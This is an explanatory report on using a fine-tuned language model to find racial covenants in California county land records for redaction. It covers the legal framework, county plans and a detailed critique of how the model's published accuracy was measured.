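# AI review of county land records for legal redaction: validation, error audits and approval by counsel

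## Racial covenants in county records, and how a machine searches for them

A racial covenant is a clause in a deed or subdivision document that bars people of named races, or everyone who is not white, from buying, renting or occupying the land. American sellers and developers wrote thousands of them in the first half of the twentieth century. The clauses no longer have legal force, but the documents that contain them remain on file in county offices, and home buyers still come across them in their closing papers. A 2021 law requires every county in California to find and black out these clauses, and a county lawyer must approve each redaction. Santa Clara County has far more pages than its staff could read, so it worked with RegLab, a Stanford University group that studies technology in government, on a language model that searches the archive and picks out pages for people to check. Other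 places have since adopted the model. Whether more places can safely adopt it depends on what mistakes such a search makes and who would notice them.

A 1940 Santa Clara deed contains the kind of covenant the search is meant to find. *AI for scaling legal reform* (Surani, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), the project team's own account, quotes its central words: "No persons not of the Caucasian Race shall be allowed to occupy" the property, except as servants of residents. The deed's covenants "run with the land", meaning they bind every later owner as well as the buyer who signed.

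### Why the clauses are still on file

The earliest known racial covenants are probably those in 1843 subdivision deeds from Brookline, Massachusetts, which prohibited sales to "any Negro or native of Ireland", according to Howard (2021), in *California Swings for the Fences to Strike Racially Restrictive Covenants*. The practice spread after 1917, when the Supreme Court struck down city ordinances that zoned neighborhoods by race and white owners turned to private contracts. The Federal Housing Administration later encouraged it by making covenants a condition of mortgage insurance. In Santa Clara County, Surani and colleagues found roughly 8,600 deeds with racial covenants, dated from 1907 to 1974. One document can cover a whole neighborhood, as in Palo Alto's Southgate, where a single covenant applied to 196 homes, according to the preprint of the same study, *AI for Scaling Legal Reform*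 (2025).

Courts stopped enforcing racial covenants in 1948, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Shelley v. Kraemer*. In 1911, thirty owners on one St. Louis street had signed an agreement barring Black and Asian residents for fifty years. The Shelleys, a Black couple who did not know about the agreement, bought a house there in 1945, and neighbors sued to remove them. The justices held that a state court could not enforce such an agreement without violating the Fourteenth Amendment. They also held that the agreement "standing alone" violated nobody's constitutional rights, because the Amendment restrains states and not private persons. The ruling therefore left existing covenants in the county records. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 made racial covenants illegal, but it did not remove old ones from the records either.

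County recorders had their own reason to leave racial covenants in place. A recorder keeps and indexes the deeds and other documents that affect land so that anyone can trace a parcel's successive owners, a sequence lawyers call the chain of title. In The Spokesman-Review's *South Hill homeowners want racist covenant removed from deed*, Vicky Dalton, whose office keeps these records in Spokane County, Washington, explained why a covenant had to stay: "We are custodians of the records." According to the Washington Court of Appeals' summary of her declaration in *May v. Spokane County* (2021), nobody physically alters a document after recording, even one recorded by mistake; the office records a corrected version and keeps both.

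Marin County's *Why do discriminatory covenants still appear in records?* explains that California's redactions also leave the original document unchanged. The recorder adds a modification document, a new copy with the unlawful words blacked out, to the permanent record.

Racial covenants can still do harm even though no court will enforce them. Stanford RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions* cites a man in Richmond, Virginia, who in 2002 refused to sell his home to a Black woman and pointed to the covenant. Daniel Ho, who directs RegLab, had to sign papers with a racial covenant when he bought his house in Palo Alto, and Stanford Law School's *Using AI to Map Racial Covenants* says the research began with that experience.

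### The size of the archive

Santa Clara County holds more than 24 million documents, totaling over 84 million pages and dating back to the 1850s. Sacramento County's *Restrictive Covenant Program Implementation Plan* puts that county's holdings at about 23 million documents, and San Mateo County's *restrictive covenant modifications* page gives about 25 million. Nationally, more than 3,000 counties keep land records, each in its own way. Michigan Public (2021) reported that most of them still had their records on paper.

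In late 2022, two Santa Clara County staff members read through 89,000 pages of deeds and found roughly 400 racial covenants, or about one for every 220 pages. At a minute a page, reading the whole archive would take about 1.4 million hours. Surani and colleagues express this as nearly 160 years of continuous work, day and night, for one person. At an ordinary 2,080 hours a year, it would take that person about 670 years.

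The county had begun with a word search. *AI for Scaling Legal Reform* reproduces its list, which included "White", "Brown", "Master" and "People" along with plainly racial terms. Such a list produces many false matches in land records, where "White" is a surname or street name far more often than it is part of a covenant. Some projects accept the extra reading this creates. *Augmenting Human-Centered Racial Covenant Detection and Georeferencing with Plug-and-Play NLP Pipelines* (Pyo and Jiao, 2025) describes Mapping Prejudice, a Minnesota project that uses word lists and approximate matching to find suspect pages, then asks volunteers to read them. A language model can reduce that reading because its output depends on the surrounding sentence rather than on one word.

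### One deed, from film to re-recording

The 1940 deed would enter the Santa Clara process as a scanned image. The county's 6 million documents from before 1980 were on microfiche, sheets of miniature film, and a vendor had scanned them poorly more than a decade before the project. If a page is illegible or missing, no later step can recover the clause. The team concentrated on documents from 1902 to 1980. Earlier deeds were handwritten, and no available software could transcribe them well. The team excluded records after 1980 because they contain protected data such as Social Security information. The machine search therefore covered about 7.2 million of the archive's 84 million pages.

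Next, optical character recognition (OCR) software turns the page image into text. Old typescript on bad film produces strange spellings. In a sample from a 1910 deed, "February" came out as "rebruary" and "acknowledged" as "aeknaledged". Elsewhere, "Caucasian" became "Caucian", which a plain word search would miss. The model can often handle such errors, but it cannot detect a covenant if the OCR omits the decisive words.

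The text then goes to the model one page at a time. RegLab further trained Mistral 7B, a small language model that anyone may download, on deed pages labeled by hand. For each page the model returns a yes or a no, and with a yes it copies out the offending passage. If a yes passes a set cutoff, the system flags the page as appearing to contain an unlawful covenant.

The model scored close to perfect on its test pages, but it can still make two kinds of error. A miss is a page with an unlawful covenant that the system did not flag. The preprint gives a hard case from Detroit, where a covenant excluded buyers who "would be injurious to the locality." Michigan's highest court read this as barring African Americans, although the clause did not mention race. A false flag is a flagged page that contains no unlawful covenant. For instance, a clause that forbids racial discrimination uses much the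 same vocabulary as one that imposes it, so the system may flag both. Dividing records into pages adds a smaller risk, since the model receives a clause that crosses a page break in two pieces.

The software must then locate the copied passage on the page image to show staff where to look. Because the model's copy may differ slightly from the OCR text, a matching program slides a window along the page's text and picks the stretch most similar to the copy. It adjusts that stretch to the nearest sentence or paragraph boundary and draws a box around it. A badly placed box can cut off part of the covenant or include the lawful clause next to it.

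Recorder's staff then review the document itself, identify the unlawful language and prepare the redaction, as outlined in the Town of Los Gatos' *Santa Clara County Restrictive Covenant Modification Program*. They can err by accepting a false flag, rejecting a correct one, or redacting too many or too few lines.

The document then goes to county counsel, the county's lawyers, who may approve it, ask for corrections or reject it. The state form, which the legal site Counsel Stack reproduces, lists two grounds for refusal, that the original contains no unlawful restriction or that the modification makes changes the law does not authorize. A lawyer can be wrong about either. After approval, the recorder's office records the modification document, indexes it and verifies the entry. An indexing error at this last stage would prevent anyone who looks up the parcel from finding the redaction, even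 if the redaction is correct.

### Counting the mistakes

Describing how well a search performs requires five terms, all standard in the software-assisted review of legal documents. Practitioners in that field used the same words in such different ways that Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack wrote *The Grossman–Cormack Glossary of Technology-Assisted Review* (2013). An invented batch of 1,000 pages illustrates the terms. Twenty of the pages contain a covenant, and the system flags 24.

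| | Covenant on page | No covenant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 974 | 976 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all pages that contain a covenant, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of covenant pages that the system flags. Here it flags 18 of the 20 and misses two, so recall is 90%. Precision is the share of flagged pages that contain a covenant. Of the 24 pages flagged here, 18 contain a covenant and six are false flags, so precision is 75%.

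Behind each flag there is a confidence score, the model's own number between 0 and 1 for how likely the page is to contain a covenant. The Santa Clara system computes it from the raw scores that the model gives to the answers "yes" and "no":

confidence = e^(yes score) / (e^(yes score) + e^(no score))

Equal raw scores give 0.5, and a lead of about 1.1 for "yes" gives 0.75. The RegLab team chose 0.75 as its threshold, and the system flags any page that scores above it. The number is only the model's estimate, so people have to check whether 80 of every 100 pages with a score of 0.80 contain a covenant.

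Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Suppose the invented system also used 0.75. At 0.50 it might flag 40 pages, 19 of them with covenants. Recall would rise to 95%, but precision would drop below 50%. At 0.95 it might flag only 15 pages, all correctly, so precision would be 100%, but it would miss a quarter of the covenants.

Precision also depends on prevalence. In the table, the system wrongly flagged 6 of 980 clean pages. On another 1,000 pages with only 2 covenants, the same system would again raise about 6 false flags, so even if it found both covenants, its precision would be 2 in 8, or 25%. Real archives are closer to this second batch, since the model flagged fewer than 2 pages in 1,000 across the Santa Clara collection. The manual pilot found covenants at a higher rate, about 4.5 per 1,000 pages, perhaps because the staff read deed books from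 years when covenants were common.

### What "safe" has to cover

The search may miss covenants, and the county may black out lawful text. Both are called safety problems, but a county could do well on one and badly on the other.

Missed covenants result from the model's imperfect recall and from failures before a page reaches the model, such as an unreadable scan or a decade left out of the search. Legal review does not catch them, because counsel sees only what the system flagged. A missed covenant stays unredacted until an owner or a title company happens to find it.

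Redaction can remove lawful text because racial covenants rarely stand alone. Many appear in long lists of subdivision rules on matters such as parking, landscaping and setbacks from the street, and those rules are generally still enforceable. Howard writes that the racial clauses have to come out with "surgical precision". A false flag removes lawful text only if recorder's staff and counsel both let it through, so human review has a real chance to stop it. But a correct flag can also remove lawful words if the blacked-out area is too wide. Precision as defined above counts pages rather than words, so it would not reflect this mistake.

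## What the law asks of recorders and counsel

California law requires recorders to search for unlawful covenants, but it does not require anyone to measure how many the search missed. Assembly Bill 1466, which became law in September 2021, added section 12956.3 to the Government Code and revised sections 12956.1 and 12956.2, which had mostly served owners who wanted to remove a clause from their own property records.

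### The recorder's duties

Section 12956.3 required each county recorder to prepare a public plan by July 1, 2022 (FindLaw, 2025). The plan had to explain how the office would identify and redact covenants, give timelines, and describe how the office would keep track of the affected homes. The section sets no deadline for finishing the search, so each county picks its own.

The law requires the recorder, in a single line, to "identify unlawfully restrictive covenants" in the office's records. Staff may read the records by hand, search for words or run a language model, all under the same rule. The law sets no minimum recall and requires no sampling of unflagged pages or outside audit. A county that found half of its covenants could file the same paperwork as one that found nearly all of them.

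Redaction comes next, "subject to county counsel approval". The recorder must index each modification document under the title "Restrictive Covenant Modification" and keep the unredacted original available to the public. This also helps with quality control, because anyone could compare a batch of modification documents with their originals years later to measure how often the county had redacted too much. The same check would not find missed covenants, because they produce no modification documents.

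The County Recorders Association of California, not the counties, is responsible for reporting to the Legislature. The section required two status reports, due on January 1 of 2023 and 2025, and does not call for a third. The reports "may describe" how many documents the counties had identified and what timelines they were following, but the section does not list error counts. The association must also hold a yearly meeting on best practices through 2027.

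The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2021), an analysis that legislators received before the final vote, lists provisions that the Senate removed from the bill, including a task force to help develop the search program and a duty to tell the current homeowner about the covenant and its redaction. Removing the duty to tell the homeowner probably makes mistakes harder to catch, because a homeowner is one of the few people with a reason to notice that a lawful rule has disappeared. Under section 12956.2, the recorder tells whoever requested a modification what counsel decided, but the owner has no right to notice when the recorder starts the process.

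### What counsel decides

Section 12956.2, as revised by the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1466* (2021), sets the test for counsel. The recorder must refuse to record a modification if counsel "or their designee" finds that the original contains no unlawful restriction or that the modification contains an unauthorized change. The state form lists these two grounds. The section's wording does not require the designee to be a lawyer.

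The time limit is a reasonable period of no more than three months from the request, "unless extraordinary circumstances apply". The section does not define those circumstances or set a penalty for missing the deadline. It is a little unclear whether the limit covers a county's own program. The limit applies to documents recorded under subdivision (a) of section 12956.2, which allows county recorders, among others, to record them. But section 12956.3, which creates the program, has its own approval requirement with no time limit.

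If the limit does apply, volume could become a problem. If Santa Clara County submitted its roughly 8,600 deeds all at once, counsel would have to make more than 130 decisions every working day for three months. A recorder can avoid this by sending smaller batches. Since the program's redactions need approval, a backlog should delay them rather than let them through without review.

Counsel's review predates the mass search and had a different purpose. A 2005 law let owners file modifications for their own property. According to the California Legislature's analysis, some review was necessary so that an owner could not "unilaterally remove a valid covenant or restriction". For example, an owner who wants to build closer to the street has a motive to black out the setback rule along with the racial clause. Under AB 1466, the same lawyer reviews the results of a search that the county itself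 runs. Errors in that search come from software and tired staff rather than self-interest, and the applicant and the reviewer both work for the county. The review may still catch these errors, but the Legislature did not design it for that purpose.

Under the test, counsel must refuse a modification that removes too much, but the two grounds for refusal do not clearly cover one that removes too little. Suppose a deed has racial clauses on pages 2 and 5, but the proposed redaction covers only page 2. Neither ground clearly applies, because the original contains an unlawful restriction and the change on page 2 is authorized. A careful lawyer would presumably still send it back, since the modification is supposed to be a complete copy with the unlawful language redacted.

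Once an approved modification is recorded, its restrictions are "the only restrictions having effect on the property", apart from any recorded after the original, and they take the original's effective date. Read literally, this provision strips a lawful parking rule of its force if the rule was redacted. A court might well reject that reading, because the section authorizes only the removal of unlawful language, but the neighbors would have to argue the point. The section also provides that an approved modification removes the illegal covenant from all property it affected, whoever submitted it. One approval for the Southgate covenant in Palo Alto would cover 196 homes.

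### Traits other than race

Counties must redact more than racial covenants. The version of section 12956.2 in force since 2023, which the law firm Epsten reproduces in *Govt. Code §12956.2. Removing Discriminatory Provisions from Recorded Documents*, lists seventeen traits: race, color, ancestry, national origin, religion, age, sex, gender, gender identity, gender expression, sexual orientation, marital status, familial status, disability, genetic information, veteran or military status, and source of income. The 2021 text left genetic information out of the test counsel applies, although the state form included it.

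Some of these restrictions are harder to judge than racial ones. A clause that bars children may be unlawful discrimination against families or a lawful age limit in senior housing. Under the notice that section 12956.1 requires on copies of old deeds, lawful age limits in senior housing do not count as restrictions on familial status. To decide whether such a clause is lawful, a reviewer may need facts about the development that are not in the document.

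If a county builds a search for racial covenants, as Santa Clara did, it can't use high recall on those covenants to claim that it has found most clauses about religion or children. The Legislature could also add protected traits. Sonoma County's *Restrictive Covenant Modification Program Implementation Plan* (2024) provides for a yearly review of the law and warns that staff may have to search documents again, or modify them a second time, if that happens.

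### The liability clause and the incentive to audit

Under subdivision (g) of section 12956.3, neither the recorder nor the county is liable for failing to identify or redact an unlawful covenant, or for redacting a lawful one by mistake. If an owner submits a modification with unauthorized changes and it is recorded, section 12956.2 makes the person who caused the recording solely responsible for any resulting liability. Title and escrow companies that help with the form during a sale are exempt.

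The Legislature probably had to give recorders some protection from damages in order to pass the mandate. The recorders' association opposed the bill unless the Legislature made the redaction program optional for each county, and the Legislature's analysis described the cost to recorders as unknown and potentially major. It would have been hard to justify holding recorders liable for every missed clause in an archive of tens of millions of pages.

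A county that pays nothing for its mistakes seems to have no financial reason to look for them. An audit takes staff time, and every missed covenant found adds a redaction to the queue.

But the immunity clause also removes a reason to avoid looking for errors. An organization that can be sued over its errors may prefer not to have a list of them, because the list would help the people suing. A California recorder can publish an estimated miss rate without giving anyone a claim for damages, so counsel has little ground to advise against an audit. On balance, the clause looks less harmful than the absence of any rule on accuracy. A line in section 12956.3 requiring each county to report what it found in a sample of unflagged pages would give counties the motive to audit that they now lack, without changing the immunity.

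### The two-dollar fee

A county can pay for the work with a $2 fee on the first page of real estate documents if its board of supervisors approves. The fee does not apply to documents recorded with a taxed property transfer or with the transfer of a home to an owner-occupier, so it falls largely on other filings, such as refinancings and liens.

The fee still lapses on December 31, 2027, unless the county board renews it. Assembly Bill 2224, which the governor signed on September 18, 2026, rewrote the fee section but kept that date. Its changes take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Franchise Tax Board's *Bill Analysis* (2026). The bill's text appears in GovBuddy's *AB 2224* (2026), a page on a legislation-tracking site. A recorder may ask the board for renewal only between June 1 and December 31, 2027, and a renewal can last up to five years.

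AB 2224 also raises the general recording fee from $10 to $15 for the first page and from $3 to $4 for each further page. The recorders' association sponsored the bill, and the bill's author argued that recorders' costs had risen while their fees had not, according to the Assembly Committee on Local Government's *AB 2224* (2026). The duty to search for covenants continues even if the $2 fee ends. The higher recording fee may not help much with that work, because it reimburses counties for recording and indexing documents and cannot exceed the reasonable cost of doing so.

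The same law requires oversight of another redaction program, which could serve as a model for the covenant program. Recorders may also charge $1 per document to remove most digits of Social Security numbers from public records. A board that approves that fee must have the county auditor conduct two reviews of how the recorder spent the money and how far the work has progressed. The reviews do not measure accuracy, but the public can read the results, and the board must consider the review when it decides whether to renew the fee. The $2 covenant fee has a similar renewal window ten years later, but the law requires no review. A county board could still request a covenant audit before it votes in 2027.

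### What the counties put in their plans

The statute leaves quality control to the counties, so the place to look for it is in their written plans. Sonoma hired a vendor, Extract Systems, to search OCR text for key words. Los Angeles County promises on its *Restrictive Covenant Modifications* page to search every document since 1850, and it sought to hire the same company in its *Request Approval of Contract #23-019 with Extract Systems for Restrictive Covenant Modification* (2023).

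Shasta County's *Restrictive Covenant Modification Plan for AB1466* describes a word-list search and some of its false matches, such as an Oriental rug, a Japanese vase and a black oak tree. Kings County's *Restrictive Covenant Modification Program Implementation Plan* starts with reading by hand because the county still has to digitize its records. Orange County's *Restrictive Covenant Modification (RCM) Implementation Plan* relies on vendors that use machine learning. Riverside County's *Restrictive Covenant Modification Program Implementation Plan* (2025), the newest of these plans, uses CovenantGuard, an application from the First American Title Company.

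| County | Search method | What reaches counsel | Record of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonoma County | Vendor's key-word search of OCR text | Suggested redaction, which counsel may correct | No log mentioned |
| Sacramento County | Existing redaction and OCR software; some handwritten records by hand | Approval packet, after staff review | Spreadsheet, available on request |
| Shasta County | Word list; staff look at every match | Modification document, after senior staff decide | Database with counsel's deadline and decision |
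| Kings County | By hand, with OCR later | Redacted document and related materials | Log |
| Orange County | Vendors' machine learning and OCR; handwriting by staff | Redacted document and related materials, after staff review | Database |
| Los Angeles County | Outside vendor | For requests from the public, the document and the state form | None described on its program page |
| Riverside County | OCR in CovenantGuard | Automatically generated redaction, after staff review | Filed as rejected |

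In most of these counties, staff check the documents that the software flagged before a lawyer sees them. None of the sources describes anyone reading a sample of the pages that the software passed over. Riverside comes closest, because its staff go page by page through a separate queue of documents that the software cannot read. This covers failures that the software can detect, but not pages that it misread and let through. Sonoma plans a quality review of the scanned images, but not of the search results.

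Riverside County had a good opportunity for an audit when it tried out its software on four full years of records (1937, 1945, 1953 and 1963), a total of 237,581 documents. If staff had also read a random sample of those documents by hand, the county would have had an early estimate of how much the software missed. The plan describes a check of the documents that the software identified, but not a hand reading of a random sample.

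A log of counsel's refusals is worth keeping. With Shasta's database, for instance, someone could calculate the share of proposed redactions that counsel refused and how long each decision took. The refusal rate would reflect only the false flags and bad redactions that staff had already let through, so a low rate could mean that staff did good work or that counsel approved everything. Someone would have to reread some of the approved documents to tell which.

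Sacramento, Kings, Orange, Colusa and Sutter counties all promise in their plans, in almost the same words, to track documents "not approved by County Counsel." The counties probably worked from a shared template, so the promise is weak evidence that they keep these logs, let alone that anyone reads them.

The timelines may also be unreliable. Orange County aimed to finish its handwritten records by July 2027, and Sacramento County aimed to finish its whole archive by December 2027. Kings County set a target of December 2029, two years after its fee could run out. Madera County's plan lists the start date as "TBD" for two of its five phases. Riverside County revised its plan in September 2025, but the table for its trial phase still lists the staff check as in process as of September 2022.

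### Who decides in other states

Outside California, a county's redaction process may not include approval by a lawyer. In Texas, under section 5.0261 of the Property Code, an owner files a motion and a judge rules on whether the clause is discriminatory. Washington's statute, RCW 49.60.227, lets owners either ask a court to strike the clause or record a modification document themselves with the county auditor, who keeps the land records. A 2021 Washington law separated the search from the redaction by assigning two public universities to look for covenants and notify owners.

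Minnesota and Nevada rely on the owner, who can record a standard form that disavows the clause. In Connecticut, where towns rather than counties keep the land records, an owner files with the town clerk.

The same search software would therefore be used differently in these states. In California, the county prepares redactions from the software's flags. Where only an owner can act, a flag is mainly a reason to write to the owner. A false flag then leads to an unnecessary letter and some confusion, and the county is unlikely to black out a lawful rule by accident. But many unlawful covenants will remain unredacted because owners ignore the letter or never get one. To redact in bulk, a county in such a state would first need legal authority and would have to decide who reads each proposed redaction before it goes on record.

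## The test on held-out pages

California sets no accuracy standard for the search, so a recorder judging the Santa Clara model must rely mainly on one published result. In *AI for Scaling Legal Reform*, Surani and colleagues ran the model on 739 deed pages held out of its training. It flagged 99.4% of the pages with a racial covenant and none of those without one, and it beat four other detectors on the same pages. This is good evidence that the model works better than a word search, but much weaker evidence of how many covenants it would miss in an archive, mainly because of how the team gathered the pages.

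### How the team gathered its pages

A model learns to recognize covenants from examples, but covenants are rare, so the team used keywords to find nearly 3,000 examples. At the rate the county's manual pilot found covenants, staff would have had to read more than 600,000 pages to find that many.

The team started with 20,000 pages filed in Santa Clara County between 1900 and 1940. To add variety, it also collected more than 10,000 deeds from other states, using county websites that allow free downloads of up to fifty records at a time. Team members searched for phrases such as "No person of" and "Caucasian" and saved the results. The article mentions seven such counties but lists six: Bexar, Denton and Hidalgo in Texas, Cuyahoga and Franklin in Ohio, and Lawrence in Pennsylvania.

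The team picked 3,000 pages from its collection because they contained words that "almost certainly indicate" a covenant, such as "Mongolian" and "Asiatic". CloudFactory, a data-labelling company, marked the unlawful passages. The team then trained early versions of the model, checked every page they flagged, and added the corrected pages to the training data. It also checked a sample of the pages they had not flagged.

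The finished set had 3,801 labelled pages, of which 2,987 (78.6%) contained a covenant and 814 did not. The 3,000 pages from the keyword round presumably make up most of the set.

### Training the model

The team used 80% of the labelled pages to train Mistral 7B further, a step called fine-tuning. The method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the model's original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the corrected matrix is

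W′ = W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is much smaller than d or k. Training adjusts r(d + k) numbers instead of d × k, which is a large part of why one graphics processor was enough.

Each example paired the text of a page with the correct answer. According to RegLab's *mistral-rrc* (2024), the model's public release page, the answer also includes a second copy of any covenant with its spelling corrected. The model's instruction defines a racial covenant as a clause that restricts who may live on, own or occupy a property by "race, ethnicity, national origin, or religion", which is wider than the name suggests. The published scores do not separate religious clauses from racial ones, so a county cannot use them to determine the model's recall for religious clauses.

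### Five detectors on the same pages

The other 20% of the labelled pages, minus a few duplicates, became the 739 test pages. The team ran five detectors on them. Keyword matching looks for listed racial terms in the OCR text, much as the county's own search had done. Fuzzy matching also accepts near-misses in spelling. Two detectors used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, without further training. The "zero-shot" version received only an instruction, and the "few-shot" version also received two worked examples. The fifth was the fine-tuned Mistral model. In the table, brackets show 95% confidence intervals, and F1 combines precision and recall into one score, their harmonic mean.

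| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Misses (of about 559) | False flags (of about 180) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 91.3% (88.9–93.0) | 97.1% (95.5–98.0) | 0.941 | 16 | 52 |
| Fuzzy matching | 99.2% (98.2–99.6) | 89.8% (87.3–91.7) | 0.943 | 57 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 99.3% (98.2–99.6) | 77.1% (73.8–79.9) | 0.868 | 128 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5, few-shot | 92.6% (90.4–94.2) | 96.1% (94.4–97.3) | 0.943 | 22 | 43 |
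| Fine-tuned Mistral | 100% (99.5–100) | 99.4% (98.4–99.7) | 0.997 | 3 or 4 | 0 |

The article does not give the counts in the last two columns, but they can be worked out from its percentages. The false positive rates for three of the detectors, 28.9%, 23.9% and 2.2%, match 52, 43 and 4 out of 180 pages without a covenant. That leaves 559 pages with a covenant, or about 76% of the test, slightly more than the article's "roughly 7 in 10".

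The intervals for precision and recall look a little too narrow because they appear to use all 739 pages as the sample. Precision is calculated only from the flagged pages, and recall only from the covenant pages. The correction is small. For the fine-tuned model, it lowers the lower limit on precision from 99.5% to 99.3% and leaves the lower limit on recall at about 98.4%.

Few-shot GPT-3.5, keyword matching and fuzzy matching have almost the same F1 but make very different errors, which a county would not see if it compared products by F1. Few-shot GPT-3.5 and keyword matching would overwhelm the county's lawyers with false flags, while fuzzy matching would miss one covenant in ten.

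Keyword matching missed covenants when the OCR had misspelled the racial term. Some of its false flags came from other OCR misspellings that happened to contain a listed term.

Fuzzy matching was supposed to fix the misspellings, but it missed more covenants than plain matching did. Its formula suggests why. The program breaks every word into runs of three letters, called trigrams, and compares them with the trigrams of each keyword:

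similarity = s / √(a × b)

Here a and b are the numbers of trigrams in the two words, and s is the number they share. A page counts as a match if any word scores above 0.75. "Caucasian" has seven trigrams, and the misspelling "Caucian" has five. They share three, so the similarity is about 0.51, and the program would miss the word unless the misspelling itself were on the list. It would also miss words that run together, such as "theCaucasianrace", which scores only 0.71, although plain keyword matching would catch it. The OCR does join words this way, as in "Stateof" and "the7th" in a sample from the preprint of *AI for Scaling Legal Reform*.

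Zero-shot GPT-3.5 missed 22.9% of the covenant pages, which Surani and colleagues attribute to a lack of similar text in its original training. Adding two worked examples to the prompt (few-shot) cut the misses to 3.9% but raised the false positive rate to 23.9%. Most of those false flags appeared to be hallucinations, in which the model "quoted" a covenant that was not on the page. The article's evidence for this is a low BLEU score, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely the model's quotation matches the passage a person marked. That evidence is weak, because the few-shot version scored 0.773 and the zero-shot version scored nearly the same, 0.787, with only three false flags. The fine-tuned model scored 0.932. A high score also matters for redaction, because the system uses the quotation to draw its box on the page.

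The comparison left out GPT-4, the strongest general model of the time, because of the cost of running it on the whole archive. Surani and colleagues estimate that processing 7.2 million pages would cost $65,998 with GPT-4 Turbo and $356 with their own model. At the same price per page, though, running GPT-4 Turbo on the 739 test pages would have cost about $7. The published results therefore show that the fine-tuned model beat a cheap general model, but not whether it would have beaten the best one.

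The fine-tuned model's score depends partly on the OCR software. In the preprint, the model's F1 was 0.986 with Tesseract, the most popular free OCR program, and 0.997 with docTR, which the team finally chose. Switching to docTR closed more than three-quarters of the gap to a perfect score. In a county with worse scans, the same model's F1 could drop by a similar amount.

### From 739 pages to 7.2 million

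In the test, about three pages in four contained a covenant, while in the Santa Clara archive the model flagged fewer than 2 in 1,000. Precision falls as covenants get rarer, and a formula gives the size of the drop. If π is the prevalence, r the recall and f the share of clean pages that the detector wrongly flags, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Fuzzy matching has a recall of r = 0.898 and a false positive rate of f = 0.022. Its precision is 99.2% at the test's prevalence. If only 2 in every 1,000 pages had covenants and the error rates stayed the same, it would find about 1.8 of them and raise about 22 false flags, so its precision would be under 8%.

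The fine-tuned model made no false flags, but it had only about 180 chances to make one. The highest false flag rate that is still compatible with such a clean result, at the usual 95% level, solves

(1 − f)^180 = 0.05

which gives f of about 1.7%. On 7.2 million pages, nearly all of them clean, that would mean some 120,000 false flags, or about 14 for each of the roughly 8,600 deeds that the project reports.

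In the full Santa Clara run, the model produced fewer than 2 flags per 1,000 pages, or fewer than 14,400 in total. Even if every flag had been wrong, the false flag rate could not have exceeded about 0.2%. The team also checked a random sample of 200 flags directly. But a county has this information only after it has run the model on its own records. To show a rate below 0.2% from the test alone, the team would have needed about 1,500 clean pages without a single false flag.

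The low number of flags also addresses a concern about the training data. *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data* (2020), a review of data sets for detecting online abuse, warns that a model trained on half abusive and half harmless text may come to predict abuse about half the time. Nearly four-fifths of RegLab's labelled pages contained a covenant, but the model did not flag pages in the archive at a similarly high rate.

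The 180 clean pages are also unrepresentative. Many were probably included because they contained a racial keyword or because an early version of the model had wrongly flagged them, unlike most pages in a recorder's office. The false positive rate for keyword matching would therefore probably be far lower than 28.9% on ordinary records. But the test also lacked some kinds of clean page found in archives. All of its Santa Clara pages dated from before the 1940s, so it could not include the anti-discrimination clauses that became common after the Fair Housing Act.

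### Covenants that rarely reach the test

Recall is calculated only from the pages that contain a covenant, so prevalence does not affect it in the same way. Recall depends on which covenants were in the test.

A page could enter the labelled set because it contained a keyword, an early version of the model flagged it, or the team sampled it from the unflagged pages. A keyword search would miss a covenant with unusual wording, and an early model trained mostly on keyword pages might miss it too. Random sampling would probably not find many either. At fewer than 2 covenants per 1,000 pages, even 800 random pages would contain fewer than two on average, and those would probably have ordinary wording. A clause like the Detroit one, which never mentions race, is therefore unlikely to have reached the test.

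In the table, plain keyword matching, which Surani and colleagues call "rudimentary", had a recall of 97.1%. That may be partly because people gathered the test pages largely by word search, and recall for the same method could be a good deal lower on a random set of covenants.

Poor scans may also be scarce in the test because a keyword search would not have found pages where the OCR garbled every racial term. Misses are most likely on those pages.

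Suppose an archive holds 1,000 covenants, 950 in familiar wording and 50 in wording that the keywords would never have found. If the model catches 99.4% of the familiar ones and half of the others, it finds about 969, a recall of 97%. A test made only of familiar covenants would still give a recall of 99.4%. If we count each deed as one page for simplicity, then with roughly 8,600 deeds found, a recall of 99.4% would mean about 50 missed deeds, and a recall of 97% would mean about 270.

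Nobody knows what share of covenants are unusually worded, but there is some evidence that the model can detect them. The earliest Santa Clara covenants that the project found date from 1907, and one of them barred "Italians, Portuguese, colored people or Spaniards". That covenant contains none of the search terms named in the article, although the full keyword list was longer. Surani and colleagues also report that the model found some oddly worded covenants that people had overlooked. They still suspect that a small number "of unusual construction" scored below the 0.75 threshold, and they list subtle wording among the system's limitations.

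Copied wording could inflate the score further. Developers tended to use one form for a whole subdivision, and ten developers account for roughly a third of the county's covenants. The team removed duplicate pages from the test, but two deeds from the same subdivision can differ only in the buyer's name and the lot number. If the team split its pages at random, such pairs would often have been divided between the training and test sets, and the training data would have included some test clauses almost word for word. Holding out whole subdivisions, or whole counties, would have been a harder test.

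The labels may be biased toward the model's answers. The preprint describes a labelling tool that showed people the model's first answer, which they could then change. Someone who sees "no covenant" may read the page less carefully, and if both the model and the labeller miss a covenant, the model's answer counts as correct.

Researchers who study online abuse face the same problem, because abusive posts are also rare and word lists are the easy way to collect them. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) compared three collections of posts and found that all of them held far more offensive or abusive material than social media in general. The effect was milder where the collectors started with a random sample and added to it, or searched for terms that were not inherently offensive. *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data* advises against word lists altogether because they produce both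 false positives and false negatives. Deeds are more formulaic than social media posts, so the distortion is probably smaller for covenants, but it should be in the same direction.

### Which counties the test covers

The article is inconsistent about where the test pages came from. Its evaluation section describes them as 739 pages "from Santa Clara County", but it later mentions evaluation documents from outside the county and results on deeds from Texas, Ohio and Pennsylvania. RegLab's page for the model describes the test pages as "from the original dataset", which covered eight counties. It seems more likely that the test pages came from several counties, since the team trained on 80% of all its labelled pages and tested on the rest.

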